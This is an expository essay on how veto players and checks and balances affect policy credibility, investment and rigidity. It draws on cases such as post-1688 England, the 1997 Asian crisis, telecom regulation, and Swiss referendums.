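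A central bank's legal independence seemed to matter much less than how governments behaved. Long-term inflation expectations were about 1 percentage point above the central bank's target in countries where most changes of governor were political, and over 2 points above it where nearly all were. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared countries by their legal protections for the central bank.

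Actual inflation rose after the changes of governor, so the results do not depend only on the opinions of professional forecasters, who could be judging a country harshly because of its general reputation. A bigger limitation is that political changes of governor were concentrated in a few countries. Most of the advanced economies had none, while in four emerging economies they made up at least three quarters of all changes. Governments may also replace a governor when inflation is already about to rise. Bolhuis and colleagues adjust for economic trends before each change, but cannot adjust for everything the government knew.

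Their definition of a political change also covers cases other than broken promises, such as Argentina in 2015, when President Mauricio Macri replaced the central bank governor, Alejandro Vanoli, with Federico Sturzenegger, who later introduced an inflation target. A veto that protected Vanoli would have made the bank more independent, but it would also have delayed an attempt to bring inflation down.

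## When does a veto protect a promise?

The same veto can make a promise believable in one country but not in another. The literature suggests four conditions for a veto to protect a promise: the veto player must want the promise kept, the promised policy must be the status quo, the veto must cover every way of reneging, and the veto must be hard for the government to remove.

### The veto player has to want the promise kept

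After 1688 the English Parliament could stop the Crown from defaulting, but most members of both houses were landowners, and a default would have allowed lower taxes on land. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, asks why Parliament nevertheless protected lenders.

Stasavage's answer is party politics. About 10 to 15 per cent of the members of the House of Commons were "monied men" with financial interests. They joined the Whig party, where a larger group of landowners wanted their support for religious toleration, a Protestant succession and war against France. In return, the landowners voted to pay the government's debts, and between 1708 and 1710 a Whig majority even raised the tax on land. The bargain held because the parties were disciplined. More than 85 per cent of MPs never voted across party lines, and Whig leaders could drop candidates who did.

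If Stasavage is right, the cost of borrowing should have depended on who controlled Parliament, and it seems to have. Interest rates were low while the Whigs held the House of Lords, and stayed low when they also won the Commons in 1708. In 1710 Queen Anne appointed a ministry from the rival Tory party, which then won the Commons by a landslide. Shares in the Bank of England fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it made holders of its short-term navy debts exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company. Rates fell sharply once the Whigs returned in 1715.

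In Stasavage's regression covering 1690 to 1730, full Whig control is associated with interest rates about 2 percentage points lower than full Tory control. The regression uses few loans and does not control for war, which had ended shortly before the Whigs returned to power. But interest rates rose in 1710, eight years into a war and without any change in Parliament's powers, so neither war nor Parliament's powers explains the rise well.

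France nearly tested the opposite case. When Louis XIV died, leaving a fiscal crisis, the duc de Saint-Simon proposed calling the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. The Regent refused, and defaulted without it. Some economists regard his refusal as a missed chance to make French promises credible, but Saint-Simon wanted the assembly to meet because he expected it to default. The king's creditors were financiers and office-holders in Paris, while most of the deputies would come from the provinces and prefer bankruptcy to higher taxes.

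In terms of the plant example, Saint-Simon expected the Estates General to have an *a* close to 1. The Whigs had a much lower *a*, although few of them were lenders. A company should therefore look for allies as well as fellow owners, because a party with no stake in a plant may still defend it if that party needs the owners' support on something else. One friendly chamber can be enough to protect a plant that several hostile ones would not.

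Stasavage also points out a difficulty for countries whose governments have often broken their promises. People there will have moved their wealth into assets that are harder to take, so when a new parliament gains a veto, few of its members may own the kind of asset the veto is supposed to protect.

### The status quo has to be the promised policy

A company will welcome a veto over tax changes only if it likes the current tax. Roberts (2018), in *Economic Policy, Political Constraints, and Foreign Direct Investment in Developing Countries*, tested this idea on more than 100 developing countries from 1970 to 2014, using several measures of political constraint and of how friendly policy was to foreign investors. Constraints attracted investment where policy was already friendly but had little positive effect where it was hostile. Roberts argues that under hostile policy they may even deter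 investors by making reform less likely. This pattern would explain why democracies seem to have gained an advantage in attracting foreign investment only after most of the world had adopted friendlier policies.

Justesen and Kurrild-Klitgaard (2013), in *Institutional interactions and economic growth*, found a similar pattern in growth, and their estimates indicate where the balance tips. They combined POLCON III with a rating of each country's property rights and legal system on a scale from 0 to 10, covering 108 countries from 1970 to 2010. In the 86 developing countries, each full point of POLCON goes with a change in growth over the next five years of

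−24.3 + 5.27 × property rights rating

percentage points. If a country's rating is 3, a POLCON score 0.1 higher goes with 0.8 points less growth over the five years. If the rating is 7, it goes with 1.3 points more. The two effects cancel out at a rating of about 4.6, somewhat below the average of 5.7.

In the same equation, a property rights rating one point higher is associated with only 0.5 points more growth over five years under an unconstrained government, but about 3 points more where POLCON is 0.5. Justesen and Kurrild-Klitgaard conclude that property rights do most for growth when the government cannot easily take them away.

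All four versions of this regression put the tipping point between 4.2 and 4.6, but it is a rough guide at best because the estimated strength of the pattern varies. The coefficient of 5.27 is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the coefficient for all countries is smaller and not significant. A second statistical method gives coefficients two to three times as large, both clearly significant.

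*Government Checks and Balances, Policy Credibility, and Foreign Direct Investment* (2023) covers 182 countries from 1996 to 2022 and compares pairs that were alike in income, trade and other respects but differed in POLCON. Where the rule of law was weaker than average, highly constrained governments received less foreign investment. Where it was stronger than average, governments with few constraints received much less. The article's other methods gave mixed results. According to the article, unconstrained governments with weak legal systems may attract foreign companies by offering them special favours, which would produce the same pattern without any blocked reforms.

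The article's main example is Liberia, where more than half the population has no legal title to the land they live on. Legislators have introduced over 25 bills since 2014 to strengthen property rights, and many stalled in a divided legislature despite the president's support. The example is weaker than it first appears, because several of the bills were agreements with particular mining and cocoa companies and had little to do with ordinary people's land titles. The land rights bill itself became law in 2018, so Liberia's veto players only delayed that reform.

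### The veto has to cover every way of reneging

A veto over new laws protects a promise only if the government needs a new law to break it. Governments can often break promises without one. For example, they can default on their debts by failing to act. If revenue falls, a government can pay its lenders only by raising taxes or cutting spending, and any veto player who refuses both can cause a default.

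Suppose that each chamber of a parliament independently sides with the lenders with a probability of 0.8. A deliberate default needs every chamber's consent, but so does the new tax that would prevent an accidental one:

| Number of chambers | Chance that they pass a law to default | Chance that they fail to pass the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 1% | 49% |

Each extra chamber makes a deliberate default less likely and an accidental one more likely. Stasavage therefore argues that lenders normally need allies at every veto point. The Bank of England's power to cut off the government's money changed this, because a failure to act would hurt the government as well as its lenders. Lenders then needed only one friendly veto player, who could stop Parliament from taking away the Bank's powers. This may be why interest rates were low between 1701 and 1708, when the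 Whigs controlled only the Lords.

A government can also use inflation to get round a veto. In revolutionary France, the National Assembly voted to honour all the monarchy's debts. The authorities then printed so much money that by August 1794 prices in Paris were rising by 60 per cent a month.

Foreign companies also face transfer risk, the danger that a government will stop them from converting their earnings and taking them out of the country. *Even Constrained Governments Steal* (Graham, Johnston and Kingsley, 2015) treats this risk separately from expropriation. The distinction matters because a parliament that would never vote to seize a foreign company's plant might accept currency controls that trap its profits.

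For telephone companies, the main danger is often the regulator. Suppose a company needs the regulator's approval for its charges. If all other prices double and the regulator leaves the charge for a call unchanged, the company loses half its real income per call, even though nobody has passed a law or seized anything.

*The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared how Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom regulated privatised telephone companies. It found that many different procedures could work, as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. Without such a credible commitment, companies would not make long-term investments.

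Investment in British telecommunications jumped even though the political system had few vetoes, as Spiller and Vogelsang (1994) describe in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*. A government with a parliamentary majority could change almost any law, no constitution limited its discretion, and it had little experience of regulating private utilities. But it regulated companies through licences, which the regulator could not change against a company's wishes unless the competition authority had first found that the company was acting against the public interest. Parliament could still have rewritten the whole system, but this rule protected companies from the regulator, who could have harmed them most easily.

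Jamaica relied on stricter rules that left its regulator little discretion. Prices adjusted continually to give the telephone company a return that many people considered too high. Spiller and Sampson (1993), in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, concede that the system looks inefficient in the abstract and that making Jamaica's promises credible hindered efficient pricing. They defend it as a "second-best" answer to the country's political circumstances and note that telephone service had improved considerably. Chile wrote its regulation into a law that was hard to change. Where a country can restrain its officials in none of these ways, Levy and Spiller conclude that public ownership may be the only feasible choice.

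Five countries are too few to show how much of the new investment came from better commitments. Rapid improvements in telephone technology and the long waiting lists often left by state companies may also have raised investment. But later experience with privatised utilities also suggests that commitments matter. Holburn and Spiller (2002) found no clear link between how countries restructured these industries and how well the reforms worked. They argue that the rules restraining the regulator matter more to long-term investors.

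### The veto has to be hard to remove

North and Weingast observe that a rule affects investment quite differently when the ruler can easily revise it. The same is true of a veto. In 1716 the French Regent let the Scottish financier John Law set up a national bank that somewhat resembled the Bank of England. But the Regent could close the bank whenever he liked, so Law had good reason to keep him happy, and the bank needed only royal approval to issue more notes. From 1719 it issued far too many, and prices in Paris rose by 70 per cent in about a year, wiping out much of the value of the government's debts.

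The Whig majority in the House of Lords gave English lenders a veto, but one that was easier to remove than it looked. By Stasavage's reasoning, that majority should have reassured lenders in 1710, as it had before 1708. Yet the Bank's shares fell, possibly because investors knew the queen could appoint new lords. In 1712 she created 12 Tory peers and the Whigs lost their majority, so lenders could no longer count on the Lords to use its veto to protect them.

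A constitution can forbid such manoeuvres, but somebody has to make the ruler obey it. Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* that limits on a ruler last only when citizens are prepared to resist together if the ruler breaks them. A ruler can make this difficult by attacking one group and leaving the others alone.

The following numbers are invented, but they capture the problem. Merchants and farmers each have 8. The ruler tries to take 3 from the merchants. Resisting costs a group 1, and the ruler fails only if both groups resist. Each cell gives what the merchants end up with, followed by the farmers:

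| | Farmers give in | Farmers resist |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants give in | 5, 8 | 5, 7 |
| Merchants resist | 4, 8 | 7, 7 |

The farmers are better off giving in, whatever the merchants do. The merchants know this, and resisting alone would leave them with 4 instead of 5, so they give in too and the ruler gets the money.

The farmers may act differently if they could be next. Suppose that the merchants will help them in future only if they help now, and that they value each year at 80 per cent of the one before. Losing 3 every year from next year would then be equivalent to losing 12 today. If *p* is the chance in any year that the ruler would attack farmers who had no allies, resistance is worthwhile when 12*p* is more than 1, or when *p* is above about 8 per cent. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will leave the merchants alone, so neither group has to resist.

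Groups that fear being the ruler's next target must also agree on what counts as a breach if they are to resist together. Merchants and farmers may disagree about whether a tax is fair, but both can see that the ruler has collected it without parliament's consent. In Weingast's account, a constitution helps citizens coordinate by setting out which acts they should all resist. England in the 1680s fits this account well. Many Tories accepted the Crown's attacks on Whig strongholds, but when James II attacked the Tories too, the parties joined forces and drove him out.

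The theory explains the past better than it predicts which vetoes will survive, because nobody can observe in advance whether citizens would resist. It also gives a foreign company less reassurance than it gives a merchant. Farmers who never expect to be treated like a foreign company have little reason to defend its plant, but they might still defend parliament's right to vote on the plant's tax if they rely on the same right themselves.

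Some of Justesen and Kurrild-Klitgaard's other results suggest that vetoes are more valuable when they are durable. The growth associated with better property rights rises with the number of legislative chambers, but not reliably with the number of parties sharing the seats. They reason that chambers are written into constitutions, while the balance between parties can change at every election. But many countries in the data had no working legislature for part of the period, so the result may mainly reflect the difference between having a legislature and having none.

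They also expected vetoes to be more credible in developing countries with long experience of democracy. The estimated interaction between POLCON and property rights is 10.7 in countries with more than ten years of democracy and 4.6 in the others, a difference well within the margin of error. When they count chambers instead of using POLCON, one method gives almost identical estimates for the two groups and the other gives a larger one for the newer democracies. These figures do not establish that investors trust an old veto more than a new one, though that is plausible.

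There is some evidence that practice matters as well as law. Trillas and Montoya, in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice*, studied telephone regulators in 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and found that legal independence alone was a partly misleading measure of a country's ability to commit. Telephone networks reached more people where regulators were independent both in law and in practice.

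| Question to ask of any veto | A case where the answer was no |
|---|---|
| Does the veto player, or an ally it needs, lose if the government reneges? | The French Estates General, as Saint-Simon expected it to vote |
| Is the promised policy already in force? | Liberia before its land rights law |
| Does the veto cover decrees, inflation, lax enforcement and failure to act? | French government debt after 1789 |
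| Would the government find it costly to remove, pack or ignore the veto player? | The House of Lords in 1712 |

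## When does stable policy become rigid policy?

A veto can meet all four conditions and still do harm, because the promise it protects may have become a bad policy. A tax rate that suited the country when the company built its plant may be far too low after a war or a banking crisis. A policy is rigid if it stays in place after circumstances have made it worse than an available alternative. How much rigidity a country should accept depends on how fast circumstances change and how badly the government would abuse the freedom to change policy.

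### How long should a promise last?

A simple model can express the trade-off mathematically, though only as an illustration. In it, the best policy is a point on a line, and each period the point moves by a random step with mean zero and variance *s*. The country's loss from any other policy is the square of that policy's distance from the best one. An unconstrained government follows the best policy as it moves, but also makes opportunistic changes that cause a loss of *b* per period.

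The alternative is to choose the best policy today and lock it for *T* periods. The locked policy costs nothing in the first period, *s* on average in the second, 2*s* in the third and (*T* − 1)*s* in the last. Its average cost is *s*(*T* − 1)/2 per period, so the lock is better than a free government as long as

*T* < 1 + 2*b*/*s*.

With *b* = 4, the limit is 9 periods if *s* is 1 and only 3 periods if *s* is 4:

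| Average cost per period | *s* = 1 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Free government | 4 | 4 |
| Policy locked for 3 periods | 1 | 4 |
| Policy locked for 5 periods | 2 | 8 |
| Policy locked for 9 periods | 4 | 16 |

These limits are short compared with the life of a power station. If an investor needs a promise that lasts 20 periods, the lock is worthwhile only if *s* is below about 0.4. A promise can last longer if it adjusts by a fixed rule. For example, if *s* is 4 and tying a tax to the price of oil removed half of the variance, the limit would rise from 3 periods to 5.

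The model also assumes that the locked policy is right on the first day. Suppose instead that the government makes one opportunistic change, causing a one-time loss of *b*, each time the lock comes up for renewal. The average loss per period is then *b*/*T* + *s*(*T* − 1)/2. With *b* = 4 and *s* = 1, the best lock lasts 3 periods and has an average loss of 2.3, compared with 4 under a free government. With *s* = 4, no lock does better than a free government.

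A veto is more flexible than a lock, because policy can still change when every veto player wants it to. Suppose one veto player wants policy to be 1 unit to the left of the best point and another wants it 1 unit to the right. They disagree as long as current policy lies between their favourites. Once the best point has drifted more than 1 unit from current policy, both want to move policy in the same direction. If they then agree on a change, policy is never more than 1 unit from the best point, so the loss never exceeds 1, however large *s* is. If their favourites are 3 units on either side of the best point, the loss can reach 9, more than twice the loss under a free government. Vetoes therefore cause the most rigidity when the veto players' favourites are far apart.

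In practice, nobody knows exactly what the best policy is. In *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty*, Gratton and Morelli treat checks as a trade-off in which a country passes fewer bad reforms but blocks more good ones. In their model, checks are more desirable where it is hard to tell whether a reform will help, where voters have little control over politicians and where governments change often. This makes the case for vetoes stronger for long-term rules with uncertain effects than for the response to a bank run.

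### Four governments in the Asian crisis

The Asian financial crisis of 1997 hit Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia within a few months, and their governments had very different numbers of veto players. MacIntyre (2001) argues in *Institutions and Investors* that both extremes frightened investors, because a government with a single veto player could quickly reverse any policy it announced and one with many could not carry out its announced policies. The risk to investors should therefore be U-shaped, falling as a country gains its first few veto players and rising as it gains more.

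| | Veto players | Response to the crisis | Fall in investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 1 (the president) | Strict reforms, then sudden reversals | Most severe |
| Malaysia | 1 (the ruling party's leaders) | Repeated changes of direction | Severe |
| Philippines | 3 (the president and two chambers) | Slow but fairly consistent | Least severe |
| Thailand | 6 or more (coalition parties) | Reforms announced but not carried out | Severe |

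Many of Thailand's 91 finance companies were in trouble before its currency fell, as a property boom ended. In March 1997 the finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, and the central bank governor told the ten weakest to raise more capital within 60 days. Several senior members of the government had interests in some of these companies and blocked the plan. The prime minister did not overrule them, because a coalition partner could bring down the government by leaving. Amnuay resigned in June. His successor suspended 16 companies, but the second-largest party in the coalition stopped him from closing them or forcing them to merge. By late July, the central bank's emergency loans to the 16 companies had reached about 10 per cent of GDP.

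In Indonesia, nobody could stop President Suharto from acting or from changing his mind. His government postponed large building projects and, under an agreement with the International Monetary Fund, closed 16 banks. While the government was carrying out the agreement, Suharto approved 15 of the projects it had postponed or put under review. One of the closed banks belonged to his second son, who soon told reporters he had taken over another bank. The central bank had drained money from the banking system in August, but from November it lent huge sums to failing banks. By the end of the year the currency had lost 54 per cent of its value.

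Malaysia changed course almost as sharply. Prime Minister Mahathir kept spending high until December 1997, when his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, cut the budget by 18 per cent. In mid-1998 Mahathir reversed Anwar's policies, then restricted the movement of capital, and finally dismissed Anwar.

The Philippine government had to win over both chambers of Congress. An income tax reform repeatedly missed deadlines before passing in December 1997. In November 1997, the Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry, and Congress did not agree on a replacement until early 1998. Yet the Philippines was the only one of the four whose credit rating did not fall sharply.

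MacIntyre concedes that four cases cannot firmly establish anything, and the countries also differed in ways that had little to do with vetoes. The Philippines had returned to international capital markets only in 1993 and had little short-term foreign debt. In Thailand and Indonesia, short-term foreign debt exceeded reserves. Thailand is also an extreme case only by MacIntyre's count, since its POLCON score was close to the world average.

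Some details also do not fit the U-shape neatly. Thailand's coalition announced a petrol tax in October 1997 and withdrew it three days later, so having many veto players did not prevent sudden reversals. The Philippines succeeded partly because President Ramos cut departments' non-staff spending by 25 per cent without asking Congress, and the central bank tightened its rules for banks on its own authority. A country may therefore be able to combine credible long-term rules with a quick response to emergencies if its veto players control the rules but not every emergency measure.

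Evidence from a larger group of countries also suggests that more vetoes are not always better. In *Credible Commitments and Investment*, Falaschetti (2003) found that private investment rises with the number of veto players over part of the range and falls over another. One suggested reason is that more veto players limit what politicians can get away with but make them harder to monitor. When six parties share power, none of them can easily exploit investors on its own, but voters may struggle to tell which one is to blame for a bad policy. Investment was also higher where rules such as term limits did not shorten leaders' planning horizons, which suggests that leaders who expect to stay in office have more reason to protect their reputations.

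### Delay when everyone wants a change

Some Thai politicians stood to lose from closing the finance companies, so their resistance is easy to understand. Alesina and Drazen (1991), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explain how reform can be delayed even when every group would gain from it. They study stabilisations, in which a government ends a large budget deficit and often high inflation. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but each group wants another to pay. Alesina and Drazen call this standoff a war of attrition, after a model from biology in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

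Suppose two groups must raise 100 in tax between them, and each can veto the other's plan. Whichever gives in first will pay 70 and the other will pay 30, so holding out longer than the other group is worth 40. Delay costs one group 6 a month through inflation. If it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other will give in this month, waiting is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, so it waits. It gives in only once it thinks that chance has fallen below 15 per cent. If the loser paid 90 and the winner 10, winning would be worth 80, and the group would hold out until the chance fell below 7.5 per cent.

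Both groups would be better off if they agreed at once on who will pay what, since they will end up paying the tax anyway and the delay is wasteful. They wait because neither knows how much the delay is hurting the other. If they knew, the group being hurt more would see that it was going to lose and would give in immediately. They would also settle immediately if they had to split the tax equally, because neither could gain by waiting.

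Alesina and Drazen describe France in the early 1920s as a textbook case. In the autumn of 1922, a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 per cent across the board. The conservatives preferred taxes on consumption, which fell mostly on the poor, while the socialists wanted a tax on wealth. Both voted the plan down, and for 18 months the government did nothing about the deficit. Inflation rose sharply, money left the country and speculators attacked the franc. A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924, but its effect was temporary and the deficit remained a problem until the right consolidated its power in 1926. The programme that succeeded then was quite similar to the one that had failed two years earlier, as the theory predicts if only the groups' willingness to keep fighting has changed.

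The vetoes that blocked a tax on wealth also hurt the government's lenders, because the inflation that followed harmed them as much as a default would have.

*Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) tested the theory on a large sample of rich and developing countries. It found that governments were more likely to stabilise during a crisis, soon after taking office, when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature with a large majority, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. Presidential systems also stabilised more readily. Programmes supported by the International Monetary Fund had at best a weak effect, though this is hard to judge because countries ask the Fund for help when they are already in trouble.

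This is the most direct evidence that constraints slow a government's response to a shock. But the study covers only how governments end crises, not the crises that constraints may have prevented. The presidents who stabilise readily also tend to run more erratic budgets and default more often than parliamentary governments. Alesina and colleagues say their results do not show that one type of government is better than another, and note that a leader who can impose a quick solution may also impose a very unequal one.

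### Can more vetoes help reform?

A veto that blocks a bad reform can make a better one possible. Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, show this with a model in which special interests try to obtain an inefficient kind of reform. Suppose a government lets traders export oil at world prices but keeps the domestic price low. Anyone with an export licence can then buy cheaply at home and sell at a large profit abroad. The partial reform therefore creates a new group that will oppose the next step, freeing the domestic price.

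Suppose the half-measure is worth 10 to the traders, and they would have to pay each veto player 6 to accept it instead of full reform. If there is one veto player, the traders pay 6 and get the half-measure. If there are two, they would have to pay 12, so they don't try, and the government adopts the full reform. The second veto player also makes it harder for a later government to reverse that reform. In this case, extra vetoes make policy both easier to improve and more credible afterwards.

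Gehlbach and Malesky found support for this theory in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These countries were all leaving central planning at about the same time, which makes them easier to compare but harder to generalise from. Countries with more veto players may also have had other advantages that helped reform, such as better prospects of joining the European Union.

The argument assumes that veto players would choose full reform if nobody paid them to do otherwise. This wasn't true of Thailand's coalition, because some of the politicians with a veto had interests in the companies that needed closing. Adding another party with such interests would have given the companies another protector. The theory is therefore a good reason not to assume that every veto slows reform, but it doesn't apply when the special interests hold the vetoes themselves.

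Tommasi and colleagues offer a different reply, based on what politicians expect to happen later. A party in power that fears its opponents will overturn its policy may lock the policy into a constitution or a treaty, even though nobody can then adjust it after a shock. In one of their models, three parties compete for places in government, and every party in government has a veto. If there are two places, each governing party has a one in three chance of losing its place next time, so it may want a lock. If there are three places, every party knows it will be in government to defend its interests, so none wants a lock, and the extra veto player makes policy more adaptable. As in the simple model of *b* and *s*, locking policy becomes less attractive as shocks get larger.

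Another of their models shows how parties can keep a bargain without locking anything in. Suppose five parties each represent a region, and every year one randomly chosen region urgently needs the whole budget of 100. If the money goes there, every party also gains 50 from the benefit to the country. But a randomly chosen party proposes the budget each year, and it could keep the money for its own region. If every proposer did that, the money would go to the right region only one year in five on average. Each party would then gain an average of 10 a year from the shared benefit instead of 50, so cooperation is worth an extra 40 a year to each of them.

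If the parties value each year half as much as the one before, that extra 40 a year from next year is worth 40 today. A proposer acting alone can take 100 now and end the cooperation, or cooperate and get 50 now plus the 40, so it takes the 100. A proposer that needs another party's consent would have to give that party at least 40 for its vote, because the other party would also lose 40 if cooperation ended. The proposer would then keep at most 60, which is less than the 90 it gets from cooperating, so it sends the money where the country needs it. The second veto makes spending respond better to shocks and also prevents the proposer from abusing its position.

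These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the parties' expectations. If they expected the system to collapse next year, cooperation would be worth nothing to them and the second party would sell its vote for little. The model also assumes that everyone knows which region needs the money. In a war of attrition, by contrast, the groups do not know each other's costs and can learn them only by waiting. Dani Rodrik has made a related argument that in democracies, cooperation over time makes it easier to bargain over how to deal with a shock.

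Tommasi and colleagues compared countries and found that stable policies did not go with poor adaptation. This is more convincing as evidence against a strict trade-off between stability and adaptability than as evidence for more vetoes. Countries with more veto players do score higher on adaptability, whether vetoes are measured by POLCON, Polity's scale or the checks count. But the adaptability scores come mostly from experts, so they share the weaknesses of other expert ratings.

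Tommasi and colleagues therefore also used a more objective sign of poor adjustment, namely government spending that rises in booms and falls in slumps. Once they controlled for income, region, legal tradition and inflation, the number of veto players made no clear difference to this pattern. So vetoes do not seem to make ordinary budgets much less responsive, although they do seem to delay the end of a fiscal crisis. Both findings can be true because a stabilisation forces politicians to decide who will bear a large loss, whereas a yearly budget usually involves smaller amounts and the losers soon get another chance.

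### Gridlock and the survival of vetoes

Rigidity can also threaten the veto itself, because voters who are tired of gridlock may let a leader remove the checks that cause it. When President Alberto Fujimori shut down Peru's congress in 1992, he argued that the legislature and the courts were blocking national reconstruction, and 71 per cent of people polled supported the closure. The poll does not prove that gridlock caused this support, since Fujimori may have been popular for other reasons.

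Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023), in *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?*, tested the idea in a laboratory in Uruguay. Each of the 243 participants played a voter in 14 situations. In every situation, an executive and a legislature each proposed either a reform or the status quo, and the participant chose between two rules. Under checks and balances, the reform passed only if both bodies proposed it. Under special powers, the executive's proposal always took effect, but the participant paid a fee, which stood for the money that an unchecked executive would take. Participants didn't know whether the reform was good, only the probability that it was and whether each body was honest or would make the same proposal regardless of the facts.

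Ending up with the wrong policy cost 80 points, and special powers cost 24 points in most groups. If a reform has a 90 per cent chance of being good, keeping the status quo loses 72 points on average and passing the reform loses 8, so special powers are worth the fee. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the status quo loses 16 points and the reform loses 64, so the participant would be paying for a policy that is worse on average.

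| Situation | Do special powers pay? | Share choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| No gridlock | No | 10% |
| Neither body is honest, reform is probably good | Yes, in most groups | 41% |
| Honest executive proposes reform | Yes, in most groups | 59% |
| Neither body is honest, reform is probably bad | No | 29% |
| Honest legislature blocks reform | No | 20% |

Gridlock made participants more willing to give up checks in every case, including when the legislature was honestly warning them that the reform was bad. Forteza and colleagues had expected the opposite effect when the reform was harmful. Participants who made mistakes on the comprehension questions were not clearly more prone to this, but the experiment was too small to establish why it happened. Many participants also made the opposite error, keeping the checks when giving them up would have left them better off.

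The experiment may have exaggerated the effect by drawing participants' attention to gridlock, since they had to say whether there was gridlock in each situation before choosing a rule. Forteza and colleagues reply that real leaders draw far more attention to it. The result for probably harmful reforms is less certain than the others, since it loses statistical significance if people in the same session tended to behave alike. Participants were giving up checks for a single decision worth a few dollars, whereas a president who gains special powers may keep them for years. Voters might be more careful with a lasting change, or they might underestimate how hard it would be to reverse.

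In the plant example, there is a 0.3 probability that the government wants a tax rise and the second body blocks it. Suppose voters respond to a block by abolishing the second body with probability *x*, and the tax then goes up. The chance of reneging becomes 0.3 + 0.3*x*, and the company's expected return falls from 120 to 120 − 30*x*. The company still builds as long as *x* is below two thirds, so a veto can be valuable to investors even if voters might abolish the second body for using it. But the second body votes on much more than the plant's tax. If it has spent years blocking reforms that voters want, *x* may already be high by the time the company needs its protection.

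## Do citizen vetoes make policy steadier?

Swiss voters can stop a law before it takes effect, both nationally and in the country's 26 states, called cantons. Research on Switzerland and the United States suggests that such votes hold down spending and borrowing. It is much less clear whether they make policy steadier or promises easier to believe, because the main studies did not measure either.

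### Who calls the vote, and who writes the question?

Hug and Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players and Referendums Around the World*, model how referendum rules affect the stability of policy and how closely it follows voters' wishes. Referendums always make voters an extra veto player, but some kinds also weaken the existing veto players. Hug (2009), in *Some thoughts about referendums, representative democracy, and separation of powers*, follows Dennis Mueller in separating votes the constitution requires, votes the government chooses to call, citizen vetoes and citizen initiatives.

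The plant's tax shows how much the rules matter. The tax is 20 per cent, the government wants 40 and the chamber wants 25. Suppose the government makes take-it-or-leave-it proposals. The highest tax it can get depends on the procedure and on what voters want:

| Procedure | Voters want 22 | Voters want 35 |
|---|---|---|
| No popular vote | 30 | 30 |
| Automatic vote after the chamber agrees | 24 | 30 |
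| Vote after the chamber agrees, but only if opponents organise a petition | 27 | 30 |
| Government may ask voters instead of the chamber | 30 | 40 |

If voters want a tax of 22, an automatic vote protects the company well. A petition protects it less, because the table assumes opponents would accept 3 more points of tax to avoid organising one. If voters want 35, neither veto helps, since voters would accept everything the chamber accepts. If the government can put its proposal directly to these voters, it no longer needs the chamber's approval and gets the full 40.

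A company therefore needs to know whether voters are closer to the promised policy than the existing veto players are, and whether the vote is required in addition to the chamber's consent or replaces it.

### How Swiss voters block a law

*Faktenblatt Referendum* (2024), a fact sheet from the Swiss parliament's staff (Parlamentsdienste), sets out the national rules. A referendum is mandatory for every constitutional amendment and for joining a supranational community such as the European Union. These changes need a majority of all voters and a majority of the cantons. For ordinary federal laws, a referendum is optional and takes place if opponents collect 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the law's publication, or if eight cantons together demand one. A simple majority of voters then decides. Until 1977, 30,000 signatures were enough, according to Social Report's *Initiated referenda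 1960-2011*.

Parliament can act faster in an emergency, because a majority of the members of each chamber can declare a law urgent and bring it into force at once for a limited time. Nobody can demand a vote on an urgent law that lasts a year or less. If the law is meant to last longer and opponents collect enough signatures, it lapses after a year unless voters have approved it by then. Parliament passed nine urgent laws in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Only one of them, the Covid-19 Act, went to a vote, and it was already in force when voters approved it in June 2021. This is a sensible answer to rigidity, because the government can respond to a shock immediately but cannot easily make the response permanent.

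The Swiss veto also has gaps. Voters cannot block the government's ordinances or the annual federal budget, so they cannot protect a promise that the government can break through either one. Parliament has some say over what else voters can challenge. In 2013 nobody could petition against a free trade agreement with China, because the lower house had refused to allow a referendum on it.

Opponents challenge few laws. Bühlmann (2024), in *Ergriffene Referenden von Jahr zu Jahr (seit 2012)*, lists the petitions year by year. In 2016 opponents collected enough signatures against 2 of the 63 acts they could have challenged, or 3.2 per cent. In 2021 they did so against 8 of 68, or about 12 per cent. Between 2000 and 2021, voters sided with the challengers 21 per cent of the time on average. Over the longer run they were harder on parliament. The Federal Statistical Office (FSO), in *Politics*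 (2024), gives these totals since 1848:

| Type of vote | Number | Share that voters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory referendum | 226 | 75% |
| Optional referendum | 209 | 58% |
| Popular initiative | 231 | 11% |

Swiss voters kept to the recent pattern in the first half of 2026. They accepted laws on individual taxation and civilian service and rejected four initiatives, according to *Parolenspiegel* (2026), the Grünliberale Partei Schweiz's record of its recommendations and the results.

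Multiplying the recent rates of challenge and defeat suggests that voters stop between one law in 150 and one in 40. If the tax rise on the plant had a one-in-40 chance of being stopped, the chance of reneging would barely fall from 0.3, and the company's expected return would rise from 120 to less than 121. This calculation probably understates the protection, because people are much more likely to challenge a law that hurts an organised group. Parliament may also drop or soften a bill because it expects a challenge, and the defeat rate doesn't capture that effect.

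But deterrence depends on somebody being able to collect the signatures. In 2015 the Swiss trade association collected 91,308 and forced a vote on a broadcasting law, which voters narrowly accepted. In 2012 opponents of tax agreements with Germany, Austria and Britain collected between 46,848 and 48,604 signatures against each, too few to force a vote on any of them. In 2013 campaigners against a higher levy for renewable energy gave up because they lacked money.

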